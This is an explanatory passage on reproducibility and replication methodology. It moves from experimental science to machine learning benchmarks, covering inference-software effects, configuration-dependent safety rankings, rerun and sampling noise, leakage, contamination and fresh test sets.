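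Abatayo and colleagues warn that the estimated correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably wrong, because the choice of claims for robustness testing depended partly on whether they had reproduced. Leaving out papers that fail a reproduction removes many of the cases that would show whether failures on the two checks go together. The problem is similar to studying whether height helps basketball players by looking only at professionals, nearly all of whom are tall.

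Noise may weaken all three correlations. A single replication can fail by chance, and a reproduction can fail because the analyst had to rebuild a dataset. Such failures would partly hide any tendency for careful researchers to produce findings that do well on every check.

Education and economics show how far apart the checks can be:

| Field | Replicability | 95% confidence interval | Reproducibility | 95% confidence interval |
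|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 63% | 32% to 86% | 25% | 6% to 38% |
| Economics | 43% | 28% to 64% | 70% | 56% to 85% |

Education had the highest replicability of the six fields and the lowest reproducibility, while economics had the lowest replicability and nearly the highest reproducibility. Only 13 education papers had completed replications, so the replicability figures are too uncertain to show that education research is more replicable. The difference in reproducibility is much clearer, and may partly reflect access to data, since economists shared theirs far more often.

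A reproduction can expose an error in the particular finding a team plans to test, even if reproducibility is generally a poor guide to which findings will replicate.

### An order for diagnosing a disagreement

When an original study and its replication disagree, it makes sense to check the explanations roughly in order of effort: computation, chance, selective reporting, deviations from the protocol, bias in the protocol, and finally the setting. The early checks mostly use existing records, while the later ones usually need new participants and are unnecessary if a spreadsheet error explains the disagreement.

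**Computation.** Someone should rerun both analyses, because the error may be in the replication. Suppose the second nap team's file listed the wrong condition for a quarter of the students in each group. Each group would then mix nappers and readers, and a real difference of 0.24 would appear as 0.12.

Chance is a possible but not especially convincing explanation for the gap of 0.38, which is about 1.8 times its standard error. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

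Selective reporting could explain why the original estimate was so large even if the true effect is small or zero. With a standard error of 0.20, the original team needed an estimate of at least 0.39 to find a significant benefit. Among studies of this size that found one, the average estimate would be 0.48 if the true effect were 0.12, and 0.47 if it were zero. The published estimate of 0.50 is close to both averages.

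Selection for significance also makes the gap less surprising. If the true effects were equal and there were no selection, the original estimate would exceed the replication's by 0.38 or more about 4% of the time. Among pairs with the same pooled estimate in which the original found a significant benefit, this would happen about a third of the time. *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (2019) develops corrections of this kind and applies them to the 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies. There, 83% of effects were smaller in the replication, and after correction the results were largely consistent with a preference for publishing significant findings.

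This calculation cannot show that a particular team selected its results. To find out, a reader would have to look for a registered plan, ask what else the team measured, and check whether it ran earlier versions of the study. Selective reporting is common enough to justify these checks. In a survey of American psychologists cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 63% said they had at least once left out an outcome that was not significant.

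**Deviations.** The next step is to compare what the two teams actually did, including anything that went wrong. If half the second team's nappers never fell asleep, that is enough to explain its smaller effect. FORRT's *Discussion* also recommends looking for differences in dropout. If students who could not sleep left the nap group early in one study, that study's groups would no longer be comparable.

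A critic who attributes a disagreement to differences between the studies should not only list them but also say why a particular difference would change the result, and by roughly how much. Critics of the 2015 psychology project named six replications that they thought had departed substantially from the originals. The project's defenders replied that the original authors had endorsed three of the six as close in the relevant respects, and that independent ratings of how similar a replication was to its original had not predicted whether it succeeded.

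**Bias in the protocol.** Even if both teams followed the protocol as written, one may have had a flaw that the other lacked, such as a noisy room or a marker who knew who had napped. A team can sometimes check for this using the old answer sheets, for example by rescoring them blind. Otherwise, it can run the two versions side by side, changing only the suspected part.

**Setting.** Differences between the participants, places or times are the last explanation to consider, because they can explain almost any disagreement and testing them takes a matched study in each setting. *Many Labs 2* also gives some reason to doubt that differences between samples are usually large enough to explain a disagreement. FORRT observes that a sceptic could also blame an unknown condition for any original result. Someone who attributes a disagreement to the setting should name the condition that matters and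 predict where the effect will return.

Strong evidence can justify considering the possible explanations in a different order. With OPERA, for example, chance was never a plausible explanation. Finding one cause also does not rule out the others, because several can act together. In the pair of nap studies, selection might account for most of the gap, and a difference in how many students fell asleep might account for the rest.

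### When a finding reproduces but does not replicate

A table in FORRT's handbook describes a finding that passes a reproduction and fails a replication as "reproducible but not generalizable". A fluke can also produce this combination, and often will in a field where most ideas are wrong.

Suppose 1,000 teams each test one idea, 100 of the ideas are right, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. About 80 real effects and 23 false ones will reach significance in the predicted direction. If all 103 results reproduce, and other teams then run close replications in the same populations with 90% power, about 8 real effects and 22 false ones will fail to replicate. None of these 30 failures reflects a lack of generalizability, because the populations have not changed.

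The two explanations predict different results if the team repeats the study both at the original university and somewhere else. Assuming large samples and no errors in the analysis, the likely results are:

| What is true | Reproduction | Close replication at the original university | Same protocol in Osaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naps help in both places | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Naps help only at the original university | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
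| The original result was a fluke | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Naps do nothing, but the protocol creates a false benefit | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

A team needs the close replication, as well as the reproduction and the Osaka study, to tell a local effect from a fluke. The last row shows a problem with another entry in FORRT's table, where success on both checks means "reproducible and generalizable". The Osaka study could reuse a biased marking scheme from the original protocol and get the same result because of that bias.

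### The experimenters' regress

A defender of the original result can always say that the replication was badly done. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that this creates a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists need to know the correct result to tell whether an experiment was done well, but they need a well-done experiment to find the correct result.

Suppose the first nap team says that the second team's failure to find the effect shows that it lacks the skill to run such a study. The second team replies that the effect does not exist, so a competent study should find nothing. Another replication may not help, because each side will judge the replication's quality by its result. Collins thought the problem was worse because written methods leave out details and much experimental skill is hard to put into words. He argued that careers, reputations and other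 social interests partly determine which side wins in deep disputes.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that scientists can check an experiment without using the disputed result, for example by calibrating the instruments or ruling out known sources of error. The nap team could check its memory test by having students study some words once and others three times. If the students remember the repeated words better, the test can detect at least some real differences, whatever it shows about naps. Physicists found OPERA's fibre fault by measuring a delay in the fibre, and they confirmed it with cosmic-ray muons, without using any neutrinos from CERN.

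OPERA also gives Collins some support, because scientists' expectations about the right answer influence how hard they look for faults. If the arrival time had matched the speed of light, they would probably have searched less thoroughly. But the evidence they found that the fibre was loose did not depend on those expectations.

The philosopher Uljana Feest accepts that it can be hard to say whether a study is a proper replication, but she attributes this more to unstated assumptions than to skills that nobody can explain. Her example is the Mozart effect, the claim that listening to Mozart improves some mental abilities. When later studies found no improvement in spatial ability, Frances Rauscher, who had first reported the effect, replied that it applied to spatio-temporal tasks, while the new studies had tested spatial recognition. Her reply could have been an excuse, but it also turned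 a vague claim into a narrower one that others could test.

Brian Earp and David Trafimow use probability to show how failures can count even when none is conclusive. Suppose an admirer of the original researcher thinks the result is 50 times more likely to be true than false. A replication then fails, and the admirer thinks such a failure is half as likely if the result is true as if it is false. The odds fall to

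50 × 0.5 = 25 to 1.

In their example, ten failures of varying quality reduce the odds to 0.54 to 1, so the admirer now thinks the result is more likely false than true.

The calculation alone does not end the regress, because a determined admirer can dismiss every replication as nearly worthless. If the admirer assumes that each failure is 98% as likely when the original result is true as when it is false, ten failures lower the odds only from 50 to about 41. Multiplying the ratios also gives too much weight to failures that share a flaw, such as ten studies with the same poor memory test. The ratios need support from checks like Franklin's. An admirer who calls a replication worthless should have to say what was wrong with it, preferably before seeing its outcome, so that others can check for the fault.

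## Repeating a machine learning evaluation on the same test questions

Most claims about what an AI model can do come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Two teams can give the same model the same questions and get scores several points apart, even if each team reproduces its own score every time. These differences can occur even though a benchmark should be easier to repeat than the nap study, which requires recruiting students.

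### The parts of an evaluation

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions. Suppose a team reports that Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, answers 71 of them correctly, a score of 35.9%. That score depends on at least seven things.

| Part | In this example | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Qwen3 4B, stored at 16 bits per number | compressing the model to fewer bits can change its answers |
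| Questions | the 198 in GPQA Diamond | another set may be easier |
| Prompt | the instructions and layout around each question | a different layout can lead to a different answer |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0, at most 2,048 tokens | a low limit cuts answers short |
| Inference software | Hugging Face's transformers library | it may alter the prompt or round numbers differently |
| Hardware | one Nvidia H100 processor | other chips may round numbers differently |
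| Scoring rule | percentage of correct final answers | it may miss a right answer in an unexpected format |

The inference software loads the model and generates its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling settings, such as temperature, determine how it chooses among them. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it chooses partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

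Tests of AI agents, which use tools and work through long tasks, raise extra issues, such as the design of the software around the model and the isolated environment it works in. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on running evaluations, mostly leaves agents to other guides for this reason.

In a comparison of two models, the questions correspond to the students in the nap study, the models correspond to napping and reading, and everything else about the evaluation is the protocol.

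### Pineau's four-way table

In 2019 the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a code-sharing policy, a checklist for authors and a challenge to reproduce papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) describes the results and classifies repeat studies by what stays the same. The table gives the paper's terms in quotation marks, followed by the nearest equivalents from the earlier sections.

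| | Same code and analysis | Different code or analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Same data | "reproducible": reproduction | "robust": robustness check |
| Different data | "replicable": close replication | "generalisable": changed-protocol replication |

Researchers still use this scheme, in which "reproducible" means what Drummond called replicable. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) applied the scheme to methods that tell people how to get an automated decision reversed.

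These terms only roughly match the vocabulary above. Pineau and colleagues call it a robustness check when a newly written program carries out the same analysis, but here that is a reproduction. In their table, the data are the questions, although the model's answers are data too. Rescoring saved answers reuses both, so it is the narrowest kind of reproduction. Asking the model the same questions again is also a reproduction if nothing else changes, but the answers may differ.

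Pineau and colleagues assumed that small changes in the tools, such as running an experiment on a different computer, were negligible. That assumption is risky for language models, mainly because of the software.

### Changing only the inference software

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested five open models, each with between 4 and 30 billion weights (the numbers learned in training). Anyone can download an open model's weights. They used four benchmarks, covering science (GPQA Diamond), mathematics (GSM8K), factual knowledge (SimpleQA Verified) and programming (LiveCodeBench). They ran each model with transformers, as a reference, and with five other programs: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama.

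They kept the weights, prompts, 16-bit precision, length limits, and type of processor the same. They also used greedy decoding, gave the model one question at a time, and averaged the results of twelve runs with different random seeds.

The biggest difference was on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points. Across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring programs was 3.3 points, and in seven combinations it was one point or less.

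Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain much of the largest gap. It added a start-of-text marker to the prompt, even though the researchers had told it to use their prompt as supplied. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. A penalty of this kind could easily harm a mathematical solution, which has to repeat the same numbers. Pape and colleagues removed each default separately and ran GSM8K again:

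| Setup | DeepSeek R1 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama with its defaults | 61.9% | 74.3% |
| Ollama without the extra marker | 69.2% | 82.6% |
| Ollama without the repetition penalty | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| transformers | 78.5% | 84.2% |

For the DeepSeek model, the two corrections add up to 19 points, more than the whole gap, so their effects probably overlap.

The DeepSeek model's low score was perfectly reliable, since all twelve runs with Ollama produced 61.87%. A team that used only Ollama might have attributed the low score to the model when the penalty caused it.

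Other differences came from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant figures, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Inference programs add numbers in different orders to save time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the program picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

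These rounding effects did not consistently raise or lower scores. One example is prefix caching, which saves time by reusing calculations from the start of a prompt. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points (seven questions) with Ollama and lowered it by half a point with llama.cpp.

Two runs can have similar total scores even when many of their answers differ. If one program correctly answers 20 questions that another misses, but misses 20 that the other answers correctly, their scores will be the same. Anyone comparing two runs should therefore compare the answers question by question.

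Rankings were more stable than scores. In 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, the five models finished in the same order as with transformers. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where the DeepSeek model answered 71 questions correctly and Qwen3 4B answered 70. With transformers, Qwen3 4B had led by 71 to 66. Most of the other models were much further apart, so these results are only weak evidence that rankings would stay the same among models with similar scores at the top of a leaderboard.

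The experiments covered only small, open models and particular versions of the software, so the size of the effect may differ for the largest models. The effect also appeared on another Nvidia chip, where the gap for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K was 17.2 points. The model's score with transformers changed by only half a point between the two chips, so Pineau and colleagues were nearly right about the computer, at least in that test.

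### How often papers name the software

Pape and colleagues also searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025 and used a language model to identify 9,018 that ran open models. Of the 2,257 papers that supplied no code, only 36% named the inference software.

The researchers conclude that papers rarely report it. Their figures for papers with code are somewhat better, since 3,860 papers, or 43% of the total, linked to code with a list of required software or a similar specification. But such a list may omit exact versions and defaults like Ollama's penalty.

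### A second study of inference software

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) tested three even smaller models, with about a billion weights each, on six benchmarks of factual knowledge and social bias. They compared five ways of running the models, first with matched settings and greedy decoding, then with each program's defaults.

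With the defaults, the variance between programs averaged 0.00190, for scores from 0 to 1. With matched settings and greedy decoding, it was 0.00074, or 39% as much. Matching the settings and removing random choice would therefore eliminate about 61% of the variance. This assumes that the sources of variation are additive, which Masoudian and colleagues say is only approximately true. Both percentages refer to the variance between programs, not to all the variation in benchmark scores.

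By default, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens and transformers after 20, while Ollama set no limit. A model that needed 50 tokens to reach its answer would fail with vLLM and transformers but might succeed with Ollama.

Masoudian and colleagues left more of the prompt formatting to the programs than Pape and colleagues did, so the 39% reflects differences in prompts as well as rounding. Two of the five options Masoudian and colleagues tested were wrappers around the same model running in transformers. One changed nothing under greedy decoding, but the other, LangChain, changed the Llama model's scores by 4.9 points on average, which the researchers attribute to how it handled prompts.

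In both studies, the effect depends heavily on the model. In the second, Gemma's average difference from the reference was never more than one point under greedy decoding, while Llama's reached 5.5 points with Ollama. A team therefore can't measure the effect of a program on one model and subtract it from another model's score.

### Safety rankings that depend on the configuration

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) varied four parts of the protocol other than inference software: the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples in it, the sampling settings, and the scoring method. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Qwen, Mistral and Yi) on five safety-related benchmarks.

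Three models can be ranked in six orders. The last column gives the share of configurations that produced the less common order for the pair of models whose order varied most.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Configurations | Orders that occurred | Largest minority for any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | repeating common falsehoods | 48 | 5 | 48% |
| BBQ | social bias | 48 | 4 | 44% |
| ToxiGen | implicit hate speech | 48 | 5 | 35% |
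| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 48 | 6 | 29% |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 12 | 3 | 25% |

On XSTest, an evaluator could rank the three models in any order by choosing the configuration. Li and colleagues took most of the configuration options from existing benchmarks and evaluation packages, and added a few less common ones. Without the less common options, five of the six possible orders still occurred.

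The table counts every reversal, however small, so it doesn't show that the models differed significantly in both directions. Three similar models may be so nearly tied that almost any change will reorder them. Some of the variation also comes from asking different questions, as with the red cards. One scoring method marks what the model writes, while the other compares the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers. On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations that used probabilities put the models in the same order. Among the configurations that marked written answers, up to 36% disagreed with the majority about the order of a given pair of models. A claim that specified the scoring method would therefore have been much more stable on that benchmark, though this wouldn't have helped on XSTest or ToxiGen.

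In a more limited check of larger models, with 32 and 34 billion weights, the gap between the highest and lowest score shrank to under 7 points on three benchmarks but remained between 27 and 63 points on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

Evaluations that use the same benchmark do not necessarily measure the same thing. Li and colleagues tested one Qwen model with three popular evaluation packages under nominally the same settings. Its TruthfulQA scores were 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%, a range of 21.7 points. Two of the packages also included BBQ, and the model's scores on it differed by 22.7 points.

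The packages scored different things. For TruthfulQA, one compared the probabilities of the full answers, another joined each answer to the question before ranking them, and the third compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. A model may distinguish true statements from false ones and still be poor at matching them to letters, so the difference in scoring is partly a problem of construct validity. Each package also drew its own 300 questions, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from scoring.

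The researchers also had to correct their own work. An audit found eight problems in their code, including one that cut off long prompts, so they reran the whole grid. At least one score changed by 51 points.

### Rerun noise and question-sampling error

All twelve runs of Qwen3 4B on GPQA Diamond with transformers gave 35.86%. As a statement about those 198 questions under that protocol, the score has no visible random error. But most readers want to know how well the model answers questions of that kind, and another 198 equally suitable questions would have given a somewhat different score. If the questions are like independent draws from a larger set, the standard error is

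√(0.359 × 0.641 / 198) = 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a range from about 29% to 43%. More reruns would not narrow it.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between reruns prediction noise and the variation between sets of questions data noise. Their variances add up to the total:

total variance = prediction variance + data variance.

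Suppose a model running at a higher temperature always gets 20% of the questions right and 48% wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 32%. Its average score is 36%. With 198 questions, the standard error is 2.0 points from prediction noise and 2.8 from data noise, which combine to 3.4. Averaging 100 runs would reduce the prediction noise to 0.2 points, but the total would still be 2.8. With greedy decoding and identical reruns, the prediction noise is zero and the whole 3.4 points comes from the choice of questions.

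NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, across the wider population of similar questions. The error to report depends on which of the two the claim is about. This is the same choice as treating the questions as a fixed or random component of the study. NIST's statistical framework, described in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), also estimates the difficulty of individual questions.

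The simple formula can understate the error when several questions concern the same passage of text, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas that account for such groups of questions. It also recommends comparing two models question by question, since the same questions are usually hard for both.

For example, Qwen3 4B and the DeepSeek model changed places on GPQA. With transformers, Qwen led by 71 correct answers to 66, or 2.5 percentage points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.8 points. If Qwen alone answered 25 questions correctly, DeepSeek alone answered another 20 correctly, and the models did equally well on the rest, the standard error would be about √45 / 198, or 3.4 points. The lead is still less than one standard error, so neither program's results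 establish which model is better at questions of this kind.

Rerun noise can also reverse close rankings. Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation*, ran four models of similar size 50 times under matched configurations. On GPQA Diamond, a single run had a 10% to 42% chance, depending on the pair, of ranking two models in the opposite order from their average scores. More reruns help here by showing which model has the higher average on those questions, but they don't reduce question-sampling error.

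Neither kind of error includes the effect of the inference software. Qwen3 4B's average GPQA score ranged from 34.8% to 38.9% across the six programs, so the choice of program could shift the score by about one standard error from question sampling.

### What to record and what to vary

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Pape and colleagues recommend different records depending on how much of the system the evaluator controls:

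| How the team runs the model | What to record |
|---|---|
| On its own computers | software and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, prompt template, sampling and speed settings |
| Through a provider's service | provider, exact model name, date, all settings, and any version code the service returns |
| Through a router that passes requests to several providers | the above, plus the provider used for each request, the routing rules and any retries |

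Numerical precision belongs on the list because it can change scores substantially. When Li and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models, the median change was 1.7 points, but the largest was 20.7.

Every team should also keep the full prompts, the raw answers and the score for each question, so that outsiders can check the scoring without running the model and compare two models question by question. They should also record failed requests. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, withdrew a finding that two families of models were inaccessible after noticing that the test program timed out after 60 seconds, because the models may only have been slow.

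Good records do not replace help from the original team. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 255 machine learning papers in which 85% of attempts to obtain the results again succeeded when the authors helped, and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the gap is probably larger than the benefit of their help.

Someone repeating an evaluation should start with the cheapest check and change one thing at a time:

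1. Rescore the saved answers with the original rule, then read a sample of them for right answers that the rule missed.
2. Rerun the same questions several times with everything else unchanged, to measure rerun noise.
3. Keep the prompt and settings but use a different inference program, after checking what each program actually sends to the model.
4. Try other reasonable prompts and scoring rules, and report the whole range of results.

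The team should choose its main configuration before seeing any scores. Someone who ran Qwen3 4B on GPQA with all six programs and reported only the best score would gain three points over transformers without improving the model. These checks cannot show whether the model saw the questions during training, so testing for that requires new questions.

### Models that outsiders cannot rerun

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private, and outsiders can only send it questions through a service. They can repeat the prompt and the settings that the service exposes, but they can't hold the inference software or hardware constant, or confirm which version of the model answered. If the score drops from 70% to 66% between March and June, the provider may have changed the model or the software, or the drop may be random variation between runs. Repeated runs on both dates would help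 to rule out random variation, but they wouldn't show whether the model or the software had changed. Open models have the same problem when someone else hosts them.

A provider can also withdraw a model altogether. Sarkar measured how consistently eight hosted models extracted the structure of a prompt, finishing on 11 June 2026. The provider withdrew four of them on 15 July. By 17 August, 10 of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available, so nobody could repeat the study as designed through that service.

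Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, and comparing them with known correct answers showed that the more consistent models were not always more accurate. One Mistral model gave slightly more consistent results than a smaller one but found 84% of the marked items, compared with 94% for the smaller model. In the saved measurements, two reasonable rules for combining repeated tests gave different results for four of the eight models.

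Saved outputs can't show how a withdrawn model would have responded to a different prompt. If a critic suspects that the original wording disadvantaged one of those four models, only someone who still has its weights can test this.

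## Testing a machine learning result on new questions and tasks

Rerunning a flawed evaluation exactly will produce the same wrong score, much as OPERA's second run again found neutrinos arriving too early. In machine learning, the best-documented flaw of this kind is leakage, in which the model gets information about the test answers that it will not have when people use it.

Researchers who train a model normally keep back part of their data as a test set, which stands in for new cases. Leakage occurs when information about the test set gets into training. It lowers internal validity because the score is then partly due to that information and not to the skill the test is supposed to measure.

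### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted leakage into eight types in three groups. In the first group, researchers fail to separate the training and test data, for instance by letting the same record appear in both. In the second, the model uses an input it should not have, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. In the third, the test cases differ from the cases the claim is about, as in a study of autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Under the definitions used here, some problems in the third group are problems of external validity instead.

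Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers that reported leakage, affecting a total of 294 studies across 17 fields. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. These totals are lower bounds and do not show how common leakage is, because the search was not systematic and most of the reviews checked only the text of papers, not the code.

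For their own case study, on predicting civil wars, they found 12 papers that tested predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four had errors, the same four that claimed complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One paper filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in, and one used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

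With the errors corrected, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which war broke out than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, so guessing scores 0.5.) Simply rerunning the four programs would have confirmed the published results. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors by reading the code and then reanalysing the data.

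The problem has continued. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, examined 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity and found leakage in about 65% of them. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in papers without it.

Many of these papers cut each person's recording into pieces a few seconds long and divided the pieces at random between training and testing. A model could then learn to recognise a person from the training pieces and identify the same person in the test. Racz and Csukly tried both ways of dividing recordings from 14 patients and 14 healthy people. One type of model scored 97% when pieces from the same person could appear in both training and testing, and 65% when they could not. Since the data and the type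 of model were the same, this is much better evidence than the comparison between papers. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* reports a similar fall with brain scans, from 94% to 66%.

Some kinds of leakage do less harm than this. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) deliberately introduced different kinds into analyses of 2,047 tabular datasets. Using the test data to put the inputs on a common scale, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Using the test scores to choose among several versions of a model raised it by 0.040 on average. Copies of test records in the training data did the most damage to models flexible enough to memorise individual records. Roth cautions that the results may not apply to images or text. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) also found large differences, with clear inflation from three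 of the five kinds of leakage it tested on eight datasets.

### Published questions in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, where published benchmarks and their answers appear. Researchers call a test contaminated if the model has trained on its questions. Contamination threatens internal validity in the same way as copies of test records in the training data.

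Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and model A has memorised the answers to 200 of them. It gets 60% of the others right, so its score is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%.

Model B, unlike Model A, was not trained on any of the test questions, and it scores 65%. A will score higher than B whenever the same test is rerun, but B is better at answering new questions of this kind. On a fresh set of equally difficult questions, A would score about 60% and B about 65%.

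A developer can search the training data for a benchmark's questions and remove them, though a simple search will miss translations and rewordings. Outsiders usually can't search a closed model's training data. They need questions the model could not have seen, either because someone wrote them after its training ended or because the benchmark's makers kept them private.

A test can also lose its value even if none of its questions enter the training data. Suppose a team builds ten equally good versions of a model, and their test scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the team keeps the version with the highest score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average. This is the winner's curse again, and researchers call it overfitting to the test set.

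### Building a fresh test by the original recipe

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked for this by building new test sets for two image benchmarks. The larger was ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models sort into categories. Researchers had competed on it for almost a decade. The table shows how the team repeated the original procedure, and what the same steps might involve for a benchmark of written science questions.

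| Step | New ImageNet test | New science test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period | writers with the same expertise |
| Candidates | search queries based on the original ones | the original instructions to writers |
| Checking | online workers, following the original instructions | reviewers, following the original rules |
| Comparison | original photographs mixed in with the new ones | old questions mixed in with the new ones |
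| Selection | match the share of workers who accepted each photograph | match the share of reviewers who answered correctly |

If the original makers discarded questions that an existing model could answer, the team should use the same model, if it is still available, to filter the new questions during the checking step. Filtering with a stronger model would make the new set harder than the original.

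Every model scored lower on the 10,000 new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The model that had been best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Yet the order hardly changed. The former leader came third, only a fraction of a point behind the new leader, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. A straight line described the relationship well:

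new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. A ten-point improvement on the old test therefore corresponds to 11.1 points on the new one. The new test supports the claim that newer models were better at this task, but not the claim that the best could correctly classify 83% of such photographs.

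### Why did the scores fall?

Recht and colleagues divided the fall into three parts: adaptation to the old test set, a difference between the two kinds of photographs, and chance. Chance could explain little of the fall, because with 10,000 photographs the 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point on either side.

They compared models from different years to separate the other two. Later models came after more years of tuning on the same test, so if overfitting had produced the gains, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, they tended to lose slightly less. This is good evidence that the progress was real, though it cannot rule out overfitting that hurt every model about equally.

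The researchers suspected that the new photographs were harder. They built two more test sets from the same candidates, using different selection rules. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who accepted them | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
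| Accepted by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Accepted most often in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The first row is puzzling because the new photographs should have been about as easy as the originals. Workers had accepted, on average, 73% of the photographs in the matched set and 71% of the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching had gone wrong because about ten workers per photograph gave only a rough measure of how clear each one was.

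For example, suppose photographs are either clear, with a 90% chance that a worker accepts them, or doubtful, with a 60% chance. In the original benchmark, 90% are clear, but among the new, unfiltered candidates, only half are. Of the photographs that exactly eight of ten workers accepted, about 6% of the original ones will be doubtful, compared with 38% of the new ones. The two groups have the same measured acceptance rate, but many of the new photographs are doubtful ones that reached it by luck.

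Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each photograph. The acceptance rate was now 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained. Most of the fall was therefore due to an error in the replication, not to overfitting in the original research. Roth cites the fall as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the old scores, an explanation Recht and colleagues thought unlikely.

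Someone who sees scores fall on a fresh test should look for different patterns depending on the suspected cause:

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Chance | the fall is within about two standard errors |
| Overfitting | the models tuned most on the old test lose the most |
| Contamination | models trained after the old questions came out lose more than models trained before |
| Harder questions | all models lose, and new reviewers who do not know which questions are old find the new ones harder |

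Suppose a model trained before the old questions appeared scores 70% on them and 64% on the new ones, while a model trained afterwards scores 80% and 66%. The first model cannot have been trained on the old questions, so its loss of 6 points suggests that the new ones are harder. The second loses 8 points more, which could come from contamination or overfitting. With 2,000 questions in each test, the standard error of that 8-point difference would be about 2 points. With only 198 questions, as in GPQA Diamond, it would be over 6 points, and chance in which questions were sampled could easily explain the difference.

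Human reviewers are an imperfect guide to difficulty because a question can be harder for models without being harder for people. On the smaller of the two image benchmarks, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old and new photographs that were hardest for models.

An easier way to avoid the problem is to divide the original questions at random before publication and keep one part private. The two parts then differ in difficulty only by chance. If models later do much better on the public part, the most likely causes are overfitting and contamination.

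### Right once or right every time

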